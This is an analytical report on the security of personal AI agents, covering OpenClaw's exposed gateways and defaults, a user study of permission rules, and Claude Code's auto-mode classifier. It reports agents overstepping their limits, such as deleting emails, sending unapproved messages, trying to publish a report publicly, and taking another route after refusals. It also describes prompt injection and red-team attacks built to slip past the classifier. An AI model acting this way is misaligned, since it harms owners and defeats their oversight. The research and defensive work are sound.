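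These totals include protected agents as well as unprotected ones. Censys found that most of the pages it could reach required a token before showing anything. Zheng and colleagues cite a March investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs that found hundreds of control pages leaking complete configuration files, including the keys to other services. That is a small fraction of the tens of thousands that scanners could reach, although nobody appears to have measured the share properly.

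A reachable login page is still a risk, because any flaw in the login affects every installation that exposes one. According to SecurityScorecard data reported by HEAL Security, 78% of exposed installations were running versions that still carried the older names. Those versions lacked the fix for a flaw that let an attacker steal the token and take over the agent if the owner clicked a malicious link. Techzine reported that this worked even when the gateway accepted only local connections. A scan for exposed installations can therefore miss vulnerable agents, and some of those it lists may be well protected.

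### How the new protections work

The pairing code controls who may give the agent commands. When a stranger writes to the agent, most chat channels reply with a code and don't pass the message to the model. The stranger can get through only if the owner approves the code. OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026) tells owners who want the old behaviour to set the policy to "open" and add an asterisk to the list of allowed senders. Requiring both changes makes it harder to open the agent to everyone by accident.

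Pairing works for people who contact the agent directly, but it doesn't stop prompt injection, because anyone can email the bakery owner without a code.

The gateway now requires a login by default, and it won't start listening for connections from other machines without one. Developers call this "failing closed", because the program refuses to act when a check is missing. The gateway also rejects tokens that are blank, copied from the placeholders in its own examples, or set to "undefined" or "null". It rejects "undefined" because an earlier bug, fixed in version 2026.1.30, could turn a missing token into that word. A new browser or phone connecting from elsewhere needs the owner's approval as well as the token.

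Unlike MongoDB's new default, this requirement also applies to operators who upgrade but keep an old, insecure configuration. After an update to 2026.1.29, an OpenClaw gateway with no login would refuse connections until its operator set one up. An operator who updates notices this immediately, but most of the installations that SecurityScorecard found were still on older versions.

The developers removed the no-login option entirely, then restored it three weeks later, in version 2026.2.19, for owners who deliberately want an open gateway that only their own machine can reach. In terms of the expected-harm sum, they first made a configuration unreachable and then allowed a less dangerous form of it. That seems reasonable, given the risk that owners would work around a complete ban.

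The last protection is a command, "openclaw security audit", which checks an installation for known problems and ranks them by severity. For example, it treats an empty token as critical and gives a warning for one shorter than 24 characters. With an extra option, it can also fix some problems itself. If an operator tells the audit to ignore certain findings, the report includes a notice that she did. The project also puts "dangerously" in the names of many risky settings, so an operator who copies one from a forum has some warning.

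To benefit from the audit, an operator has to know that it exists, run it from a command line and understand the results. It will probably be run most often by the most careful operators, who need it least. There seem to be no figures on how many people have used it.

### One trusted owner per gateway

The maintainers design OpenClaw for a single trusted owner, or for a group who trust each other completely. They recommend separate gateways for people who don't. Their documentation lists behaviours they don't count as vulnerabilities, and they regard letting the agent run commands without approval as a deliberate choice.

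There is a good case for this. The owner can already run any command on her own computer, so an agent acting for her can't do anything she couldn't do herself. Asking her to approve each command would send dozens of prompts to her phone, and research on Android and coding agents suggests she would soon stop reading them. She would lose time and might wrongly believe she was still supervising the agent. The maintainers also avoid promising to keep several users of one agent separate, which they couldn't guarantee. Such an agent uses the same model, tools and credentials for everyone, and no one knows how to make a language model reliably keep their instructions apart. Tokens, network settings and separate accounts on the computer can enforce a boundary around the whole gateway with fixed rules. A small open-source project can then concentrate on flaws that let someone cross that boundary.

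The weakest step in the argument is from trusting the owner to trusting what the agent does for her. Prompt injection can redirect the agent without anybody logging in. Zheng and colleagues cite a test of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's default protections succeeded only 17% of the time on average. The agent can also misunderstand an honest request. They describe an agent that was told to organise old emails and deleted many of them, which the owner had the right to do but never decided to do.

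The position also assumes that owners use the recommended setup. A researcher found that one form of private-network login could bypass the token on some connections. Miggo's *GHSA hff7 ccv5 52f8* (2026) records that the advisory described the recommended setup as unaffected. A careful operator can learn from this that she is safe, but not how much harm a flaw could do across all the configurations people run.

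The maintainers have since become somewhat more cautious. According to Zheng and colleagues, versions 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1 made the agent run commands in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what they can reach, when the operator hasn't chosen how commands should run and the necessary software is present. A beginner may well not have that software. The March release also blocks plugins by default when a scan finds dangerous code or fails to finish, unless the operator explicitly overrides the block.

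### Aegis4All: asking the agent to check itself

Zheng and colleagues argue that existing advice fails people without technical training because they don't recognise the risk, can't find out what to do about it in language they understand, and lack the skills to carry out the fix. The researchers' answer is Aegis4All, a free OpenClaw skill that people use by typing ordinary phrases to their agent.

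"Safe check" makes the agent run OpenClaw's own audit and some additional checks, then calculate a score out of 100. A failed check deducts 7, 4 or 3 points depending on its severity, and a partial problem deducts half that. "Inject rules" adds 146 lines of safety instructions, such as a rule to ask before doing anything destructive, to files that the agent reads at the start of each session. "Show guide" offers six repair manuals, and the agent can carry out some of the steps itself.

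On the researchers' two machines, the score rose from 58 to 76 on Linux and from 62.5 to 76.5 on Windows. The skill can find and change settings, but the score is a poor measure of safety because the researchers chose the weights and the same tool that recommended the repairs graded the results. Part of the Windows gain came from adding a file that keeps passwords out of published source code, which doesn't help a baker who never publishes code. Part of the Linux gain came from requiring pairing codes for strangers, which OpenClaw already does by default on most channels. The agent on the Windows machine still had administrator rights, because the skill did not make changes that required shutting down the gateway, and moving the agent to a more limited account would have required that.

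The researchers then tested the skill on ten volunteers with no background in programming or system administration. All ten completed the scan and made at least one repair, and their average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30. Six completed all the repairs, but with so few participants, the true rate of full completion could be anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

Understanding the manuals seemed to affect whether participants finished the repairs. Of the seven who said they basically understood the manuals, six finished every repair, while none of the three who found them confusing did. If there were no connection, a split this clear would happen about one time in 30. But participants rated their understanding after the task, so those who had struggled may have been more likely to call the manuals confusing. Usability averaged 63.5 out of 100. Confidence in configuring an agent rose from 2.4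 to 2.9 out of 5 but remained the lowest-rated item on the knowledge questionnaire.

Unlike the Android users whom Felt and colleagues observed, these participants knew that the study was about security. The study shows that some beginners can improve their settings when somebody gives them a tool and a reason to use it, but not whether they would look for the tool themselves or whether the settings would still be in place a month later. It also had no comparison group that used only OpenClaw's built-in audit.

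A more basic weakness is that Aegis4All's rules are text that the model is supposed to follow, and nothing outside the model enforces them. A malicious email that gets the agent to ignore its owner could also get it to ignore the rules. And since the agent performs the check, a compromised agent could report a good score. Installing the skill also means trusting something from ClawHub, where automated screening is unreliable. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of 67,453 submitted skills in which all three scanning tools flagged only 0.69% of the skills that at least one had flagged as malicious.

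### What users reported

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) studied what people wrote about OpenClaw rather than testing it in a laboratory. The researchers collected over 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026, and 358 security-related reports from the project's GitHub page. Two language models picked out 1,218 Reddit posts that might concern security. People then reviewed these and kept 162, along with 180 of the GitHub reports.

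The researchers labelled each report using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, assigning several labels where a report described several problems, for a total of 521 labels.

| Type of weakness | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access: missing logins, excessive permissions | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of private data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection of malicious instructions or input | 87 | 16.7% |
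| Running untrusted code, including skills | 61 | 11.7% |
| Poorly protected passwords and keys | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network weaknesses | 22 | 4.2% |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 18 | 3.5% |
| Missing logs and alerts | 18 | 3.5% |

Access failures were by far the largest group. They included gateways left open, weak logins, permissive defaults, and agents that went beyond what their owners intended. One person who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram reported that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an agent with access to messaging can, by default, send messages across conversations and services. That default may explain part of what happened, and a new owner might well not expect it.

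These percentages describe what people complain about, not how often things go wrong. Akhond and colleagues note that a label means a report contains evidence of a weakness, not that anyone confirmed an attacker could use it. Reddit posts received about two labels each and GitHub reports about one, so Reddit users' concerns count for more in the total. People also report only the problems they notice. An owner may see that her agent sent an unwanted message but never find out that it leaked a password.

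The models' filter may also have missed some relevant posts. Akhond and colleagues checked about 500 of the roughly 24,000 rejected posts by hand and found no mistakes, but because relevant posts were so rare, the filter could still have missed more than a hundred.

The access category also combines operators' mistakes with faults in the program, so we can't use it to determine how much responsibility belongs to each. It does show that the public counts of exposed gateways missed some of the problems, because an agent can have far more access than its owner realises even when no scanner can detect its gateway.

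Akhond and colleagues also collected 543 suggestions from replies to the Reddit posts. The most common was to limit the agent's access (27%), followed by isolating it from the rest of the computer (17%). One commenter recommended giving the agent a separate GitHub token that could only propose changes to code. This is good advice, but it leaves the work to the operator, who has to know that such a token exists and how to create one. In at least one case, the developers did some of that work. After a GitHub report that owners couldn't easily see what they were approving, the developers changed the control page to display pending actions and require explicit approval for them.

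## An experiment with people who do not work in software

An approval prompt protects the bakery owner only if she turns down the actions she would object to. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people without a software background do this. Yan compared asking people about every action with two ways of asking less often. In one, actions were reviewed automatically and only doubtful ones were referred to a person. In the other, people wrote permission rules before the agent started, which were standing instructions to allow, ask about or block whole classes of actions. The rules gave the worst protection of the three, even though people had chosen them calmly and in advance.

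### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan recruited American adults through the testing service UserTesting on 4 and 5 August 2026, excluding anyone who worked in the software industry. Of the 121 people who finished, 113 met the criteria Yan had set beforehand. They took about 11 minutes on average and received $10.

All participants supervised the same imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. It sorted out email and a calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and tidied up the travel plans in the evening. The day's tasks required eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the task authorised. In these, the assistant tried to call the airport to confirm the flight, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, announce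 publicly that the user was travelling, read bank transactions and read private messages. Participants saw a plain description of each action but no label marking it as required or overreach.

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny all 18 actions. A second group of 44 had automated review, for which Yan had a Claude model judge each action the day before recruitment began. The model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant. Those ten were all seven overreach actions and three required ones, such as the airport ride.

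The remaining 35 people each wrote four rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each rule, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead automatically, ask first or never take the action, with no option preselected. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside these categories, and the assistant took them without asking.

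### Which design blocked the most

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 142 of 238 (60%) | 166 of 308 (54%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Out of seven overreach actions, each person with rules let through about 1.4 more than a person who approved every action and about 1.0 more than a person with automated review.

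A study that makes several comparisons is more likely to find a difference by chance, so Yan also applied a correction for this. After the correction, the difference from per-action approval was still statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the difference from automated review narrowly was not (p = 0.068). Yan added this check after the study, but it was stricter than the planned analysis, so it doesn't make the result look stronger than it is.

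The group that had to approve each action let 94% of the required actions run, so its higher rate did not come from refusing everything. Automated review allowed 97%, and the rules group also allowed a high percentage.

The data did not support either of Yan's predictions, that rules would save people time and that they would match people's stated preferences better than automated review. Writing the rules took about half a minute on average, which used up much of the time saved by having fewer prompts. The remaining saving over per-action approval was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. A longer trial might show a benefit, because people write the rules once and have fewer prompts every day.

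### Most rules only postponed the decision

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16, and "allow" for 10. Of the 35 participants, 16 chose "ask" for all four categories. The rules group faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants as prompts. Participants denied 66 of those and approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

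People with rules approved 67% of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action and 46% in the group with automated review. They had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A rule about spending covers both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so "allow" would let the assistant buy the pass and "never" would stop it from booking the ride. Yan suggests that narrower rules, based on the amount or the recipient, might be easier to commit to. But breadth can't be the whole explanation, because many people also chose "ask" for private information, where every action was overreach. In that category, 23 people chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". Although they couldn't have known it when they wrote the rule, if all 35 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of overreach,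 about the same as with automated review, without blocking any required actions.

Some people also hesitated to turn firm views into rules. Before the task, Yan described two examples from each category and asked what the assistant should do. In 22 cases, someone in the rules group answered "automatically" to both examples or "never" to both. They wrote the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

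The experiment can't show why this group approved more of its prompts. One guess is that people who have just told the assistant to ask first take the prompt as a sign that everything is working, and relax. Part of the gap comes from who saw the prompts, since the people most opposed to an action could block it with a "never" rule, and those still seeing prompts were probably more willing to say yes.

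### What happened to the bank transactions

The assistant offers to read the user's recent bank transactions to help with the trip budget. Nobody asked it to open the account.

In the group that had to approve or deny each action, all 34 people saw the request and 12 (35%) allowed it, so the assistant read the transactions in those cases. In the group with automated review, the model referred the request to all 44 people, and 18 (41%) allowed it.

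In the rules group, the outcome depended first on each person's rule for private information. For the 10 people with a "never" rule, the assistant skipped reading the transactions without asking, then told them it had done so. For the 2 with an "allow" rule, it read the transactions straight away. The other 23 got a prompt, and 15 of them said yes. The assistant therefore read the transactions for 17 of 35 people, or 49%.

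This count includes the cautious people who never saw a prompt, so their absence from the prompts can't explain why the rate was still higher than in the other groups. Chance could easily explain a gap of this size on a single action, but the same pattern appeared with the other six actions, which is stronger evidence.

The 10 "never" rules worked as intended, and they also stopped the assistant from reading private messages that evening. They produced 20 of the group's 31 automatic blocks. "Ask" rules let people change their minds, and they often did. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never do something like this, but had written an "ask" rule and then got a prompt. Participants approved 24 of those actions.

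Participants were largely unaware of this. All three groups reported a high degree of control, and their ratings of effort, uncertainty and understanding did not differ reliably.

### Whether software can apply the rules

Yan checked the categories of all 18 actions before the experiment, so they were all correct. A real product would have to work out the consequences of whatever tools its owner connects. Yan built a separate program for this, called a mapper, which uses a language model to predict what a tool can do from its name, description and list of inputs.

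Three people independently labelled 120 tools to test the mapper. Yan used 20 of them to refine the mapper's instructions and kept the other 100 for the test. On those 100, the mapper's labels exactly matched the people's 69% of the time. It identified the main action correctly for 90% of all 120 tools, compared with 78% for keyword search and 76% for broad scopes such as "read" and "write".

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The mapper missed 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. At that rate, an owner who forbids deletion and connects seven tools that can delete things should expect one of them to stay unblocked.

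Asking the owner about uncertain cases helped only a little. It reduced the share of missed tools from 14% to 11% but raised the share of harmless tools interrupted from 4% to 7%. The mapper was usually confident even when it was wrong, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below its threshold for asking. It was also inconsistent on difficult tools. When Yan ran it ten times on ten of them, five received different action labels on different runs, while ten clear ones got the same labels every time. A product could keep a rule's effect stable by storing the first answer, but that answer might be wrong.

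None of these tools was designed to deceive the mapper. The mapper relies on tool descriptions, so someone who makes a malicious tool could write a misleading one. It also can't distinguish safe uses of a general-purpose tool from dangerous ones. Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. The experiment's rules therefore had an advantage they would lose in practice, and they still blocked the least.

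### How far to trust the result

The assistant was imaginary, and no participant's money or messages were at risk. People may approve more freely when they have nothing to lose. On the other hand, supervising the assistant was the participants' only job for 11 minutes, and more than a third of its actions were overreach. An owner at work would see far more harmless requests between the doubtful ones and would be thinking about other things. When 1,053 paid professional testers each met one dangerous command during a coding session, they caught only 13.6% of the commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Over a working week, most owners would probably not reach the 60% that Yan measured for per-action approval.

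The intervals are so wide because the groups were small. Assignment was also random only at first. The software randomly assigned people to the three groups, but Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone, to bring it closer in size to the others. More than half of its 35 members joined this way, and they could have differed from the earlier recruits. When Yan repeated the analysis with only the 94 people from the first stage, the differences grew slightly, to 25.0 points against per-action approval and 19.0 against automated review. Late recruitment therefore doesn't seem to have caused the result, although this check includes only 16 people who wrote rules.

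The comparison with automated review is the least informative for anyone choosing a product. The model had flagged every overreach action, so no participant was harmed by a missed one, and it could not block an action itself. This group's results show how people respond to ten well-chosen prompts. A deployed reviewer would miss some overreach and could block some without asking, and the experiment gives no estimate of either.

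### Perhaps people wanted some of these actions

Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't require it, even if the participant wanted it. But a traveller who says yes when an assistant offers travel insurance has authorised it, so calling her answer a failure of protection seems wrong. The clearest example is the airport call, which people across the three groups approved 98 times out of 109.

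Leaving out that call changes little. The group that had to approve each action would then have blocked 68% of the remaining overreach, the group with automated review 60%, and the group that wrote rules about 45%. More importantly, people assigned at random should want much the same things on average, so if one group approves far more than another, the design must be influencing their decisions.

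That still doesn't establish which group decided better. People facing 18 prompts may have refused things they would have enjoyed, such as the lounge pass. At the end of the study, participants reviewed each action that had run and marked it as fine, unwanted or uncertain. Those answers would show how many approvals people regretted, but Yan's paper doesn't report them.

An earlier study gives some idea of how much of this is preference and how much is error. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 Americans which data an assistant needed for various tasks and which it could share. When participants recognised that data was unnecessary, they still agreed to share it 38% of the time, so some of them evidently didn't mind. The figure was 78% when they wrongly thought unnecessary data was needed. Participants chose to let the assistant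 always share entertainment data in 56% of cases, but financial data in only 22%.

If the same is true of Yan's participants, some who opened their bank records didn't mind, while others thought the trip budget depended on it. Designers should leave the first group alone and could help the second by stating in the prompt that the task can go ahead without the data.

It also matters what people approved, because Yan's blocking rate gives buying $12 of insurance the same weight as publicly announcing that one's home is empty. In the rules group, 15 of the 31 people asked about the announcement approved it, compared with 7 of 34 in the group asked to approve every action. The gap was similar for permanently deleting the timesheet, which 17 of 29 approved in the rules group and 12 of 34 in the other. These approvals are worrying even if "overreach" is too strict a label for buying insurance.

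### Whether expertise changes the decision

Nobody seems to have given Yan's task to software professionals, so we can only compare them indirectly. Of the 107 practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission prompts carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then stopped caring because the requests all looked alike. Another described reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver something.

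Practitioners seemed to know which requests deserved attention. About 77% said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% said they would never give it full administrator control of a computer. The bakery owner would have to recognise such a request before scrutinising or refusing it.

Practitioners also sounded stricter about private information. In the survey, 59% said they would never let an agent have their email or other personal information, while 10 of Yan's 35 rule-writers (29%) chose "never" for that category. This is only weak evidence that expertise makes people firmer. The practitioners were describing what they would do, and Yan's participants often approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Refusing is also easier for a programmer, because a coding agent can usually do its job without reading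 email, whereas the bakery owner installed her agent largely to deal with her email.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, which tests more directly whether careful professionals are careful with approval prompts. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected changes line by line were more careful about several risky kinds of action, possibly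 because they had something concrete to check.

These are also self-reports, and they don't show that hearing about incidents makes anyone careless. Together, though, the surveys suggest that expertise helps people make prompts less important more than it helps them read prompts. Half of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed set limits before the agent starts, and 82% were more willing to grant a request when the agent worked in an isolated environment.

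Salerno and colleagues give designers advice that they did not test. Prompts should show whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't. Activity records should highlight the important actions, because 58% of practitioners wanted a lasting record, but 42% sometimes did not read all of an agent's reasoning for lack of time or energy. Products should also distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what its user meant it to do. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well.

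The last suggestion, from Salerno and colleagues, is to let people say whether they are rejecting a single action or the whole approach. An interviewee who had turned down several requests from the coding agent Codex found that it stopped asking and carried on by another route, and couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. With this option, someone in Yan's simulated day who refused the agent access to her bank account could also forbid it to work out her spending from emailed receipts. She would be making a standing rule with a real case in front of her, which Yan's participants lacked when they wrote theirs. The participants might still have chosen to be asked again next time.

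## Claude Code: replacing approval prompts with automated review

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads and edits files on the operator's computer, runs commands and uses online services. Not all of its operators are programmers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the healthcare company Garner Health gave it to all 550 of its employees.

Claude Code used to need explicit approval to edit a file or run a command, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the operator. That day, the software developer Simon Willison described it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) as an alternative to turning off every check.

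At first, operators had to turn on auto mode. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. A user writing as timwei (2026) says in *Claude code 新手篇 8.5： Auto mode* that the default was extended to every plan on 25 September. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, confirms that sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan. Exceptions include organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Scripts that run Claude Code unattended also start in manual mode, and Claude Code then refuses any action that needs approval unless the operator has arranged approval in advance.

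In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on the individual and team plans. The change would extend that default to people like the bakery owner, but Anthropic's published evidence for it comes from coding.

### How an action is approved or blocked

Suppose the bakery owner asks Claude Code to update the prices on her shop's website, whose files are in a folder on her laptop. Claude Code checks each action through a fixed series of steps and stops at the first one that determines whether the action is allowed.

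It first checks her permission rules, which allow, ask about or block certain actions. "Ask" rules still bring up a prompt in auto mode, and "allow" rules don't cover some dangerous actions.

If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder without review, so it can open the price list and rewrite the web page immediately. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justifies this by noting that programmers can check such edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of every file. The bakery owner may never have set up version control, and without it a bad edit could be hard to undo. Claude Code does make exceptions for files that control the agent itself, and it asks her the first time the agent tries to read something outside the folder.

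The classifier, the model that conducts the automated review, checks nearly everything else, including most commands, web requests and actions in connected services. It receives the owner's messages, the agent's proposed actions and any standing instructions for the project. It doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, because the agent could use them to argue for a bad action. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, which might contain a stranger's instructions. A separate check scans those contents and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Withholding so much information from the classifier makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent cancels a job that the owner never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

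In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier worked in two stages. It first gave a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. It then reviewed anything it had flagged, reasoning step by step, and cleared most of the false alarms.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so the owner usually doesn't have to do anything. Auto mode is the default for Anthropic's own staff. In one of their sessions, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

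After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. If the owner approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes. These limits stop an agent from trying one variation after another until one is allowed.

In auto mode, Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier gives no usable answer. Some deletions, such as erasing the owner's whole home folder, are too destructive to leave to the classifier. In a terminal, Claude Code asks the owner directly and refuses if she doesn't answer within two minutes. Anthropic warns that the check for these deletions can miss some commands.

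### Broad allow rules and hard denies

An operator who is tired of approval prompts may write a rule that allows any command beginning with "python". Although the rule names only one program, it permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files, send them to a stranger or start other programs. In auto mode, the rule would also let the most powerful commands bypass the classifier. Claude Code therefore suspends such rules when auto mode starts and restores them when the operator leaves it.

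Narrow rules stay in force because each covers one routine command. They can still allow a harmful command if somebody adds an option that the rule's author didn't foresee. A setting suspends all rules that allow shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), but then the operator has to wait for the classifier's decision on nearly every shell command.

The classifier follows its own written rules, but a clear request from the operator overrides most of them. For example, it normally blocks a "force push", which can overwrite a project's shared history. It should allow one if the operator asks the agent to force-push a particular branch, but not if the operator only asks it to "clean up the repo".

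No request can override a hard deny. The built-in one blocks data exfiltration, which means sending code, passwords or other secrets to an outside destination. An operator who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This helps protect someone who might be talked into sending secrets out, or who doesn't realise what her request involves.

Operators can add their own hard denies, but in doing so they can accidentally remove the built-in one. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a custom list replaces the standard list unless it includes the entry "$defaults". An administrator who adds a rule to protect the payroll files but omits that entry could therefore remove the rule against exfiltration. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is meant to prevent this kind of error.

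### What operators did with the prompts

Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because if 98% of requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 98%.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, which shows that they engage with plans. A plan appears once and describes the whole task, while a permission prompt interrupts the work to show one command. People reject plans for many reasons, including changing their minds about what they want, so the rejection rate doesn't establish that they would spot a dangerous plan.

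Users' settings are stronger evidence that people wanted to avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Rules allowing every shell command accounted for 5%, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any command. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those who had written rules, so the share of users whose rules allowed almost anything was either about 48% or about 24%.

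In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly to people who were already skipping the checks. For them, a classifier that catches most dangerous actions is a clear improvement. The August default mainly affected people who had never chosen a mode and were still getting prompts. Those who had set up Claude Code to bypass the checks kept that setting unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, so the new default, like MongoDB's, did little about risky settings that people had already chosen. Whether it made the people who were still getting prompts safer depends on how well they had been reading them.

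### Testing people against the classifier

Anthropic hired its 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command would not run even if the tester approved it.

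By Anthropic's counts, the testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone stopped. A hurried person's approval therefore adds very little to automated review, at least with commands like these.

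People also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after at least 50 earlier prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, those who saw it late may have been less careful from the start.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. People protecting their own projects would probably refuse more commands, but their performance would have to improve more than sixfold to match the classifier. A bigger problem is that Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the commands. A classifier with written rules against well-known dangers will do best on clear examples of those dangers, and the study provides little evidence about actions that are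 harmful only because the operator didn't want them.

Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands either side refused in the study. This matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

### What the classifier gets wrong

In the March evaluation, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and found a false alarm rate of 0.4%. It also tested the classifier on 52 real cases of overreach by agents that were trying to help, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

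In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission for a force push. The airport lounge pass in Yan's experiment raised a similar question about consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tested did more harm than good.

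When harmful actions are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most blocks are false alarms. In a hypothetical case where 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, a classifier with the March error rates would block about 8 of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. Roughly five out of six blocks would be unnecessary, and the operator might start overriding them by habit. The agent's search for another route reduces this risk because it settles many false alarms before they reach a person.

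Soon after auto mode's launch, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it with deliberately ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, they report that most of the unsafe actions got through, but caution against comparing this result with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model and lengthened its list of blocked actions. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code now tells the classifier whether any exist. Ordinary edits in the working folder still skip the classifier.

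### Flagged sessions from real work

To see what happened in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

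These are percentages of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 10. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session.

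Users also chose their own mode at the time, and some chose according to the risk. Vorwerck interviewed Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more work where mistakes have severe consequences, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

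The bias could also go the other way. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code runs nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, which suggests that people give it longer tasks with more opportunities to do damage. A fairer test would randomly assign willing users to a mode and count the serious harm in all their sessions. More simply, Anthropic could compare the same accounts before and after their default changed in August.

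### Attacks and hidden behaviour

Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The overall share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic notes that these attacks were designed to fool the classifier, so the rate on ordinary work would be different.

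Trajectory Labs created 72 prompt injection scenarios and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode. But with the checks bypassed, only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded on average against the latest Claude models, so little of their resistance can be attributed to the classifier.

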